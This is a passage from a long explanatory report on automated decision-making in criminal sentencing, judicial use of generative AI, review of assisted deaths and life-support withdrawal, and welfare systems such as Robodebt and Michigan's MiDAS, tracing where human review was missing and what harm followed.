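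False positives are also hard for courts to notice. When a judge detains someone who would have done nothing wrong, no event reveals the mistake, whereas a violent crime by someone the judge released becomes widely known.

### *Loomis* and *Ewert*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, that the method assessed him as a member of a group, and that it took his sex into account.

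In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may read a score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence on their own. Each report containing a score must also warn in writing that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

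This solution has practical weaknesses. A judge who is warned that a score may be unreliable still does not know how far to discount it, and can honestly list other reasons for a sentence without knowing whether the score affected how strong they seemed. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that courts may consider the tool but may not rely on it, though an observer cannot tell which a judge has done. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Experiments can test whether judges resist such scores.

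The Supreme Court of Canada placed the duty to check risk assessment tools on the prison service that used them. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the service used to assess his risk. The tools could affect his security level and his prospects of parole. Their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and the service had known of this concern since 2000 but had not done the research to resolve it.

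In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the majority held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had used risk scores for years without finding out whether they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not have to prove that they were inaccurate. The judges rejected his constitutional claims, however, and did not order a new assessment of his risk.

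*Ewert* seems the better model for a tool used on thousands of people. A single defendant cannot test a formula, and a sentencing judge with a heavy caseload has little time to do so. The agency has the data and can spread the cost of testing over every case. Citron made the same argument about examining benefits software.

### Scores that close off a hearing

Both courts assumed that a person would make the final decision. But under a Louisiana law in force since August 2024, only prisoners whom a scoring system called TIGER rates as low-risk may go before the parole board. Richard Webster reported for Verite News and ProPublica in April 2025 that the system had rated Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70, as a moderate risk. He lost his chance of a hearing, although he had spent years in rehabilitation programmes. The score relies heavily on facts that a prisoner cannot change, such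 as age at first arrest and work history before prison.

The Louisiana parole board still has human members who can release prisoners, but they do not review the file of anyone above the threshold. Those prisoners are denied parole without any human review, which can keep an old or sick person in prison until death. The process also has the same fault as Ohio's capital statute, because a fact that the designers left off the list cannot affect the outcome.

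A score threshold can allow exceptions, as it does in the federal prison system. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners earn time credits towards earlier transfer out of prison. To use them, they normally need a minimum or low risk score on a tool called PATTERN, but a prisoner with a higher score can ask the warden to approve an exception. How much this protects prisoners depends on how often wardens agree, but a human can at least examine the case.

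### Judges and generative AI

A judge or clerk can consult a language model without any statute, contract or line in a pre-sentence report, so a model can influence a judgment less visibly than a score can. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a federal appeal court had to decide whether an armed robber had "physically restrained" a cashier, which would lengthen his sentence. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking three language models, ten times each, what the phrase meant. The answers varied in wording but shared a core meaning that matched his own reading. He suggested that models might help judges establish what ordinary words mean, but did not propose that they decide cases.

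In 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, included answers from ChatGPT in a ruling about an autistic child's medical costs. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted the ruling in 2024 because the judge had used the program after reaching his decision. But it held that such tools may not replace human reasoning, and it asked for national guidelines.

In 2025, Judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew a ruling in a civil case after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and other mistakes that the court had missed. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The lawyers could find the mistakes because a false quotation is easy to compare with its source. They would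 have had more trouble detecting a model's unfair summary of the evidence.

Court authorities have responded to AI mostly by issuing guidance. Interim guidance for the American federal courts, issued in July 2025, advises judges to verify whatever AI produces and not to delegate core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised twice in 2025, permits uses such as summarising text, advises against legal research with public chatbots, and makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. California required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a written policy by December 2025. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI in making its decisions without first consulting the public. China's Supreme People's Court instructed judges in 2022 to treat AI output only as reference material. The European Union's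 AI Act classes AI systems that help judges interpret and apply the law as high-risk.

None of these rules allows a program to pass sentence, but most depend on the judge's own care, and few require the judge to tell the defendant that a model played a part. Loomis knew that a score was in his file, but a defendant who does not know a model was involved cannot ask what information the model used or challenge what it left out.

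## Who may approve an assisted death or the end of life support, and could software do it?

When a patient asks for an assisted death, usually nobody has the job of arguing against it, in the way that a lawyer usually argues against a defendant's execution. The approval procedure therefore has to catch any treatable depression or pressure from relatives that an assessor has missed. Some countries allow euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, and some allow assisted suicide, in which the patient performs the final act. These countries differ on who should check a request and when.

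### Approval before the death or review after it

| Place | Who assesses the request | The state's own check |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The doctor who will carry it out and an independent doctor | A regional committee, after the death |
| Belgium | The same, plus a third doctor if death is not expected soon | A federal commission, after the death |
| Spain | A responsible doctor and a consulting doctor | A regional commission, before the death and again afterwards |
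| Victoria, Australia | A coordinating doctor and a consulting doctor | A health department permit before the death and a review board afterwards |
| England and Wales (a bill that did not become law) | A coordinating doctor and an independent doctor | A panel of three, before the death |

Dutch law sets six conditions for an assisted death. The doctor must be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also inform the patient, conclude with the patient that no reasonable alternative exists, consult an independent doctor who has seen the patient, and act with proper medical care. The independent doctor only gives an opinion, so the doctor who will carry out the request makes the final decision. After the death, that doctor reports to the municipal pathologist, who forwards the file to one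 of five regional committees. If the committee finds a breach, it informs the prosecutors and the health inspectorate.

Belgium has a similar system. Its Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counted 4,486 deaths in 2025. About a quarter of the patients were not expected to die soon, and in such cases Belgian law requires a third doctor's opinion and a wait of at least a month.

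Spain was the first country to make a commission approve each request for an assisted death in advance, according to *The role of the ethics expert in Spanish legislation on euthanasia* (Ramos-Pozón, 2025). Once two doctors agree to a request, a doctor and a lawyer from the commission examine the case, and if those two disagree, the full commission decides. Advance review takes time, and health ministry figures show that about a quarter of people who applied in 2023 died before the process ended, though many would probably have died during a shorter one too. A court challenge can add far more delay. In Catalonia, the commission approved a young woman's request in 2024, but her father went to court, a judge suspended the procedure, and the litigation lasted more than a year.

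In Victoria, an Act of 2017 requires the doctors to obtain a permit from the head of the state health department. In late 2025 the state parliament passed amendments that widen eligibility and shorten the wait between requests. Officials have three working days to check the doctors' documents, and they do not meet the patient. Of the checks in the table, this one would be the easiest to automate, because a program can confirm that forms are complete and dates are in order. It would also be the least likely to reveal that a patient lacked capacity, whether a person or a program did it.

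The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have covered adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live. It first required approval by a High Court judge, but the House of Commons replaced the judge with a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. The panel had to hear from at least one of the doctors and, unless circumstances were exceptional, from the patient. Any one member could block approval. A patient who was refused could ask for a second panel, but relatives could not challenge an approval in the same way. The Commons passed the bill by 314 votes to 291 in June 2025. Members of the House of Lords then proposed more than a thousand amendments, and the bill ran out of time in spring 2026.

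### *Mortier v. Belgium*

A country that reviews assisted deaths only afterwards relies on its reviewers being independent. In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights examined Belgium's safeguards for that independence. Tom Mortier's mother had suffered from depression for about 40 years. A doctor ended her life at her request in April 2012, and the hospital told her son the next day. The doctor also co-chaired the federal commission that reviewed the death.

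To protect privacy, the commission normally read only an anonymous part of each report and voted to see the names if something seemed wrong. Anonymity made it hard for members to notice a colleague's conflict of interest. By custom, a member who recognised his own case kept silent, but no rule required him to withdraw.

The Court accepted that a state may permit euthanasia without breaching the right to life, provided that it guards against abuse. It also accepted review after the death, because Belgian law imposed substantial safeguards beforehand. It found no violation in how the doctors had handled the request. But it found that Belgium had violated the right to life by failing to adequately guarantee the commission's independence and by taking too long over the criminal investigation that followed the son's complaint.

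Under *Mortier*, a state may therefore allow assisted deaths without having a judge or commission approve each one before it happens. If it relies on later review, it must do more than rely on custom to keep the doctor concerned out of the review's decision, and it must promptly investigate any plausible complaint.

### Seven failures in more than 11,000 reviews

*Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie), records 10,341 reported assisted deaths in 2025, up 3.8 per cent on the year before and about 6 per cent of all deaths in the Netherlands. In seven cases the committees found that the doctor had not met the legal conditions. Five of these concerned the way the doctor carried out the procedure. In the sixth, the doctor had been present while the independent doctor spoke to the patient. In the seventh, nobody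 had obtained an independent psychiatrist's opinion on a patient with a mental disorder.

The committees received 10,341 cases but reviewed more than 11,200 because they were clearing a backlog. Seven of the reviewed cases failed, including two from 2024, so the failure rate was about 0.06 per cent.

Each file first goes to a secretary, a lawyer on the committees' staff, who decides whether it raises questions. In 2025 the secretaries thought that 95 per cent did not. A lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor then judge those files online. They moved 65 of them to a meeting for fuller discussion. Some cases always go to a meeting, including those of minors and of patients with advanced dementia or a psychiatric disorder. Before finding against a doctor, a committee must invite the doctor to explain and must show its draft to all the other committees.

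The committees had 54 members at the end of the year. If three people examine every file, each member handled an average of about 620 files that year. This does not show that they read carelessly, but with so many files, the sorting matters a great deal because it determines which few hundred cases the committees discuss in person.

The low failure rate may mean that Dutch doctors follow the rules. In their *Annual report 2022*, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees counted 13 failures, or 0.15 per cent, and concluded that doctors act with great care. The number has stayed low since, with six failures in 2024 according to a paper of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. It is reasonable to expect few failures, because two doctors have already examined each request, doctors know that a committee will read the file, and many doubtful requests never result in a death.

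The other reading is that the committees cannot detect most failures. The doctor under review writes the main report, and the patient can no longer correct it. On three of the six conditions, including the voluntary request and unbearable suffering, the committee asks only whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced that the condition was met. Some cases also never reach a committee. A government-commissioned study of deaths in 2015 estimated that doctors reported only about 80 per cent of euthanasia cases, partly because some did not regard what they had done as euthanasia.

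Miller and Kim (2017), in *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide not meeting due care criteria in the Netherlands*, studied how the committees reasoned when they found that a doctor had not met the due care criteria. Miller and Kim identified 33 such cases from 2012 to 2016 and could read the published judgments in 32. In 22 of these, the doctor had broken only procedural rules, on consultation or on carrying out the request. The other ten concerned substantive conditions, most often whether a reasonable alternative existed. Even in these ten, the committees mainly criticised the doctor's conduct and seldom said whether the patient should have received euthanasia.

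The failure rate alone is not enough to tell which of the two readings is correct. The committees would report a rate of 0.06 per cent if one case in 1,000 broke the rules and they detected 60 per cent of those, or if one in 100 did and they detected 6 per cent. To find out, independent researchers would have to take a random sample of approved cases, interview the doctors and relatives, and count the breaches the committees had missed. For now, the figures are fair evidence that doctors follow rules whose breach would show in the file, such as the requirement to seek a second opinion, but much weaker evidence that every patient had capacity and was free from pressure.

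These figures leave out wrongful refusals because the committees receive no file when a doctor refuses a request. The committees note that refusals may be more common than euthanasia itself. NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026) reported a drop in requests from people with mental illness, but the committees had counted deaths, which fell from 219 to 174.

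### How doctors judge capacity

The usual test of decision-making capacity, developed by the American researchers Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, treats understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice as four separate abilities. For example, a patient with cancer may understand the survival figures and repeat them perfectly, but not appreciate that they apply to her because she insists that the scan belongs to another person.

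Doctors normally presume that an adult has capacity and test it only if they have reason to doubt it, although many experts want a formal assessment whenever someone requests assisted suicide. A diagnosis of mental illness does not by itself show that a patient lacks capacity. Ramos-Pozón cites studies in which many patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder could make responsible decisions about their health.

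Studies of how well assessors agree often use kappa, a statistic that is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997) asked five doctors to judge from videotapes whether people with mild Alzheimer's disease could consent to treatment. The doctors agreed in only 56 per cent of judgments, with a kappa of 0.14. In a later study by the same group, doctors who applied specific legal standards agreed in 76 per cent. Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers use a structured interview with psychiatric inpatients in London, and kappa reached 0.82. These results suggest that assessors can agree well if they ask the same questions and apply the same standard.

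All of these patients were deciding about treatment, and the evidence on assisted death is more limited. Samuel Doernberg, John Peteet and Scott Kim (2016) read 66 published Dutch reports on psychiatric patients who had received euthanasia. In eight of these cases, the doctors disagreed about the patient's capacity. More than half of the reports gave an overall judgment of capacity without discussing the separate abilities.

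Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, systematically reviewed 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. Six of these tested all four abilities for the decision at hand. The researchers could obtain five of the six, and none of those five could be used for assisted suicide without limitations or changes.

The main difficulty is that these instruments assume an illness and a proposed treatment. Several measure appreciation by whether patients acknowledge both, which makes little sense if someone has refused all treatment or lives where the law does not require an illness. One instrument was designed for patients considering a particular psychiatric treatment, and the designers of another advised against using it in complex cases. Studies suggest that assessors' own values and conflicts of interest can affect the verdict, but only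 a Swiss form reminded assessors to examine them.

Kupsch and colleagues also explain that the accuracy of any such instrument is hard to check because there is no accepted standard for who has capacity. For most of the 23, researchers had reported how well assessors agreed. To check accuracy, developers often compared the instruments' results with experts' opinions, or with a short memory and thinking test that is itself unsuitable for judging capacity.

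Ramos-Pozón objects to the four abilities themselves. He thinks the most common instrument based on them focuses on thinking and neglects values, emotions and the patient's life story, so he recommends longer interviews and wants ethics experts on the Spanish commissions. A patient's choice can be hard to understand without knowing that history, but two assessors may be less likely to agree when their assessment depends more on interpreting the patient's life.

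### Nitschke's proposal

Philip Nitschke, a former doctor from Australia who founded the campaign group Exit International, wants software to assess mental capacity. He is best known for Sarco, a device for assisted suicide. Its developers plan to add a program that would question the user about their identity, state of mind and understanding of the decision. The device would work only if the user passed, and no psychiatrist would need to be involved.

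Nitschke argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent, so a person's access to assisted death depends on which one they see. Research on agreement between assessors partly supports him, especially where they follow no common method. A program could ask everyone the same questions and apply the same threshold. It would have no moral or religious view of suicide, but its designers might, and they would choose the questions and the threshold.

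A program could be consistent and still be wrong, however, for example if it passed every well-spoken person with severe depression. No independent validation of Nitschke's test has appeared, and one would be difficult without an accepted standard. Researchers could compare the program's results with psychiatrists' assessments, but Nitschke rejects those assessments as the standard.

Disagreement between psychiatrists can also be useful, because if two of them reach different conclusions about a patient, that is a good reason to wait and find out why. With a single automated verdict, there is no disagreement to prompt that check.

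Software may also miss pressure from other people. The Dutch committees want the independent doctor to speak to the patient alone for at least part of the visit, because even eye contact with a relative may stop a patient from speaking freely. A program that questions somebody at home cannot easily tell who else is in the room, or whether somebody has rehearsed the answers with them. A person who fails may also keep trying until they pass, unless the system limits attempts and verifies identity reliably.

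Nitschke's plan is a private proposal, and no state is known to have accepted such a test as proof of capacity. If one did, the decision would be made without any human review.

### Models that classify Dutch cases

Spitale, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested software on a less ambitious task in *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports*. They collected the 72 Dutch case reports available in English and checked whether software could tell if the committee had found the euthanasia justified. The committee had found it justified in 56 cases and not in the other 16, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right in 78 per cent of cases.

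The simplest of the three methods, logistic regression, used counts of words and short phrases and learned how strongly each was associated with a verdict. The researchers divided the reports into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. The model was right in 93.1 per cent of cases. Its only errors were classifying five of the 16 unjustified cases as justified. A language model with no training on euthanasia cases was right in 88 per cent, and GPT-4, a much larger language model, was right in all 72.

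The perfect score is limited evidence that GPT-4 could judge a case itself. The committees write their reports after reaching a verdict, in order to defend it, so GPT-4 only had to recognise a conclusion the text already argued for. GPT-4's answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether everyone in the report agreed that euthanasia was justified, it answered "no" for every contested case, including those the committee had approved.

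The sample also differs greatly from the committees' normal work. More than a fifth of its 72 cases were failures, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases reviewed in 2025. In the full caseload, a program that approved everything would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time and would find none of the failures. A useful test would give a model the original files without the verdicts, and measure how many failures it found and how many sound cases it flagged by mistake. A model trained on past verdicts would still learn to overlook whatever the committees had overlooked.

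Spitale and colleagues also trained a model to write fictional cases that might help train staff or other models. They judged 30 of 50 cases plausible and ten implausible; the other ten were unfinished. They did not intend to replace the committees. They warned of automation bias, noted that no standard tests exist for AI in bioethics, and suggested small, closely monitored trials in which software flags difficult issues for people to discuss.

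### What the law would allow

The committees have shown interest in technology as their workload grows. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide*, examined three places where Dutch practice might use AI. The EU AI Act would probably class most of these uses as high-risk but would not prohibit them.

A doctor might use software to assess a request for an assisted death or to perform the act. Dutch law does not forbid a doctor to use software when judging capacity or suffering, but professional guidelines require a conversation in person, and the doctor can be liable for harm the tool causes. Software cannot replace the independent doctor, because the statute requires a physician who sees the patient. The statute also expects a physician to take proper medical care when performing the act, and it is doubtful that handing this task to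 a machine would satisfy that requirement.

The law leaves the most room for software in the review after death. It does not prescribe how the secretary sorts incoming files, so a program could help sort them, and van Kolfschooten sees no legal bar to letting it do so alone. A program could also advise the committee on cases that raise no questions, but Parliament would have to change the law before a program could decide those cases by itself.

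Three people now look at every file that the secretary considers unproblematic, and in 2025 they disagreed with the secretary 65 times. If software did the sorting and they came to trust it more than they trust a colleague, they would miss some cases like these. The committees could limit this risk by sending a random sample of the files the program marked "no questions" to a full meeting, without telling members how it had classified them.

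On 30 January 2026, Britain's House of Lords debated a broader restriction, an amendment to the Terminally Ill Adults Bill that would have banned AI from the assisted-dying process. Critics called it too blunt. Software may have helped to read the scan behind a patient's prognosis or typed up the doctor's notes, so a complete ban could exclude patients because of the equipment their hospital uses.

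Lord Falconer, who sponsored the bill in the Lords, relied on criminal liability instead. The bill required named doctors to assess the patient, and helping someone to die would have remained a crime outside its procedure. A doctor who let a program make the assessment would therefore have risked prosecution. That risk gives doctors a strong reason not to delegate the whole assessment, and an identifiable person remains answerable for the decision. Liability is less effective against a doctor who meets the patient briefly, reads a program's summary and signs. That doctor has made an assessment, at least on paper, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove otherwise after the patient's death. A narrower amendment could have listed the judgments that a person must make after speaking to the patient, such as whether the patient has capacity or is being coerced, and still allowed software for transcription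 and reading scans.

### Withdrawing life support

Doctors who stop life-sustaining treatment usually face fewer formal checks than doctors who assist a death. Doctors in the Netherlands may withdraw treatment they consider futile, and guidelines encourage them to discuss it with colleagues and the family. The UK Supreme Court held in *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018) that doctors need no court order to stop treating a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness if they and the patient's relatives agree that treatment is no longer in the patient's best interests. If they disagree, a judge can decide. In Texas, a hospital committee can support a doctor who wants to stop treatment against the family's wishes, and the family then has 25 days to find another hospital.

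Futility has no fixed definition, so whether a patient's treatment continues may depend on which doctor is on duty. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, tried to identify the criteria doctors use. They invited 75 intensive-care specialists and trainees at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 completed the experiment. Each considered 25 imaginary patients and chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a trial week or withdraw it. The descriptions varied in 12 respects, including age, frailty, expected organ damage, and whether the patient or family would probably accept future disability.

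From these choices the researchers estimated how much weight the doctors gave each factor. The model adds up the weights into a score for continuing (*C*) and another for a trial week (*T*), with the score for withdrawal fixed at zero. The predicted share of doctors who would withdraw treatment is 1 / (1 + e^*C* + e^*T*). Age had the largest effect overall, and the patient's or family's values also ranked among the most important factors. The expected length of stay made no significant difference, although doctors had said beforehand that it would.

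The model's published weights show how much its prediction can depend on one entry. An invented example is a patient of 70 who is moderately frail, is not improving, suffers severely and would probably be left with some heart, lung and neurological damage. If future disability might be acceptable to this patient, the model predicts that about 24 per cent of the doctors would withdraw treatment. If it would most likely be unacceptable, the prediction is about 76 per cent. The computer cannot find out which is true, so somebody has to talk to the patient or the family and then reduce what may be a long and uncertain conversation to one of two options.

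The finished tool shows a doctor what percentage of colleagues would probably make each choice and uses colour to show which choice each factor favours, but it gives no recommendation. The percentage describes opinion among 36 doctors, not whether the majority is right, and Thoral and colleagues warn that it could reinforce majority views. In similar experiments elsewhere, members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did.

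The imaginary patients had no diagnosis, and each doctor saw them at a single moment. On a real ward, doctors watch how a patient responds over days, meet the family again and revise their opinion. The model also leaves out religion, staffing and the pressure on beds. The clinician must still consider everything the 12 factors omit and decide whether the majority would be wrong about this patient.

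## What went wrong when agencies decided on benefits and medical care by computer?

The intensive-care model from Amsterdam leaves the decision to a doctor, but several welfare and health agencies have let software bill people for debts, stop payments or cut care on its own, usually to save money. Courts and public inquiries later established which safeguard was missing in some of these programs and how the errors were discovered.

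### How Robodebt calculated a debt

In Australia, the more a person earns in a fortnight, the less income support they receive for it. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office also has figures from employers, but these may give only a total for the year. For years, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two sets of records and picked out the roughly 20,000 cases a year that most strongly suggested an overpayment. An officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference was still unexplained, asked the employer for more exact pay records.

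The scheme later known as Robodebt removed most of these steps. It began with trials in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview of how it worked by Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme. The department set out to check 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years. A program compared the records, and the recipient was told by letter to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the program raised a debt. The department could then deduct money from current benefits, take a tax refund or send in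 debt collectors.

A simplified example shows how this could create a false debt. Suppose a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. One woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
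|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None, as she claimed nothing | A$0 |
| Reduction based on the average | None, as she claimed nothing | A$425 |

Subtracting the free A$150 from A$1,000 leaves A$850, and half of that, A$425, is the false reduction each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, it comes to A$5,525. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the claimed debt to A$6,077.50, although she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

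Averaging is reliable only if a person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. An expert witness for the royal commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially unlikely to have steady earnings over a tax year, because the tax year does not coincide with the academic year. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis which found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. The method usually got the amount wrong, although some of these people may still have owed money.

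### The recipient had to disprove the debt

Under the old procedure, officers gathered evidence before they decided that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, the department gave recipients a figure and left them to disprove it. The letters could concern earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former employer that they had claimed benefits. Officials left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

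Many people never saw the letter because the department used old postal addresses or online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent contacted the department, so officials could expect the program to raise debts against many people who had not replied. Others confirmed their employer's annual total because it was correct, without being warned that the program would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process.

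The scheme grew from about 1,000 recipients in the last stage of its trial to 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as officers had previously reviewed in a year. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase. The software was simple, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of rigid business rules that could not depart from set actions. An officer who telephoned the woman in the example could have learned within minutes that she had lost her job halfway through the year.

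### The deaths

The commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices. Holmes was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. Nobody has a reliable total of the deaths the scheme caused. Counting everyone who died after receiving a notice would not provide one, because some would have died in the same period anyway.

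Rhys Cauzzo was 28 when he took his own life in January 2017. A debt collection company had been pursuing him for about ten weeks over A$17,000. The New Daily (2023), citing the commission's findings, reported that the company had sent him six letters and telephoned 13 times. The government later reduced the debt to zero and refunded what he had paid. After his death, the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, wrote to his mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively", according to AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. The case bears on the need for prior review because the later correction repaired the financial loss but could not undo his death.

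### Why the scheme survived so many warnings

In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. Officials in the other department then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet and said that the way payments were calculated would not change. The commission found that at least one of them had deliberately misled ministers.

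Journalists and welfare organisations exposed the false debts within months of the online launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017, but officials at first withheld the 2014 advice. They later handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman accepted that the program calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and ministers cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

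People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because its members ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. One member ruled this way on 8 March 2017. The department did not appeal. It corrected the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, so independent human review helped only the people who reached it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

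Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, which let it avoid a ruling. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, then told the department that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. That November, the government conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts on averages alone.

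### What the government has paid

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled unpaid debts. It settled a class action in 2020 and distributed about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants later challenged that settlement because the royal commission had uncovered new evidence, as TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* explains.

On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a second robodebt settlement, with A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which makes an average of A$3,800 each, and that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who ask for an individual assessment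 must wait until at least mid-2028.

The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Monthly update March 2026* (2026). One, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence, according to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended law reform, including a clear route to review and a body to audit automated decisions.

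### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a program called MiDAS in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it compared claims with employers' records and could spread a worker's pay evenly over weeks when the worker had earned nothing. But the agency used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, which requires an intention to deceive.

When a claimant's records did not match, the program sent the claimant a short questionnaire with set answers, often through an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or chose certain answers, the program could issue a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the benefit, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The missing safeguard was a person who would ask why the records differed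 and whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone, since a missed message shows neither.

Claimants' lawyers, reporters and a federal lawsuit in 2015 exposed the problem, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that year. It reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and withdrew 93 per cent. A wider review in 2017 found errors in 85 per cent of about 40,000 fully automated findings. In roughly 22,600 others, where staff had played some part, the error rate was 44 per cent, which is still poor for a procedure that accuses people of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped.

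Refunds did not compensate people who had gone bankrupt while the state was taking their wages. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued for damages, but the state argued that they had no right to any. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion column in The Contrarian against automated refusals, also cites this sum.

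### Home care cut by formula

An error in a benefits program can also leave someone without physical help. In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to set disabled people's hours of care. Nurses still asked people about their needs but could no longer decide the hours. Instead, the program used the answers to place each person in a group with a fixed allowance. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

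Calo and Citron describe an amputee whose care the program reduced because he had "no foot problems". Some people were left alone for hours without access to food, medicine or a toilet. Arkansas had removed the nurse's power to correct an absurd result, and the people affected received no useful explanation. Their lawyers found errors the agency had missed, including mistakes in how the program handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. A federal court stopped the agency from using the system, and in 2018 a state court struck down the rule behind it because the agency had not given the public proper notice.

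Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply, and the letters announcing the new amounts gave no meaningful reason that people could dispute. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the claimants obtained it through the court and found that the state had discarded most of the original data and built the formula from a small, unreliable set of records. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. The state had not tested the formula properly, and a hearing officer reviewing one person's budget would probably not have discovered its flaws, because they lay in records about other people.

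### Medicaid stopped by missed appointments and missing data

Indiana had replaced much of its caseworkers' role with call centres and a computer system run by contractors. Omega Young, who had cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital, and the system cut off her cover. She won her appeal in 2009, the day after she died. A clerk with a list of missed appointments could have made the same mistake without any advanced software. Young had no caseworker to find out why she had missed the appointment before her cover ended. Complaints from many other people led the state to cancel the main contract later in 2009.

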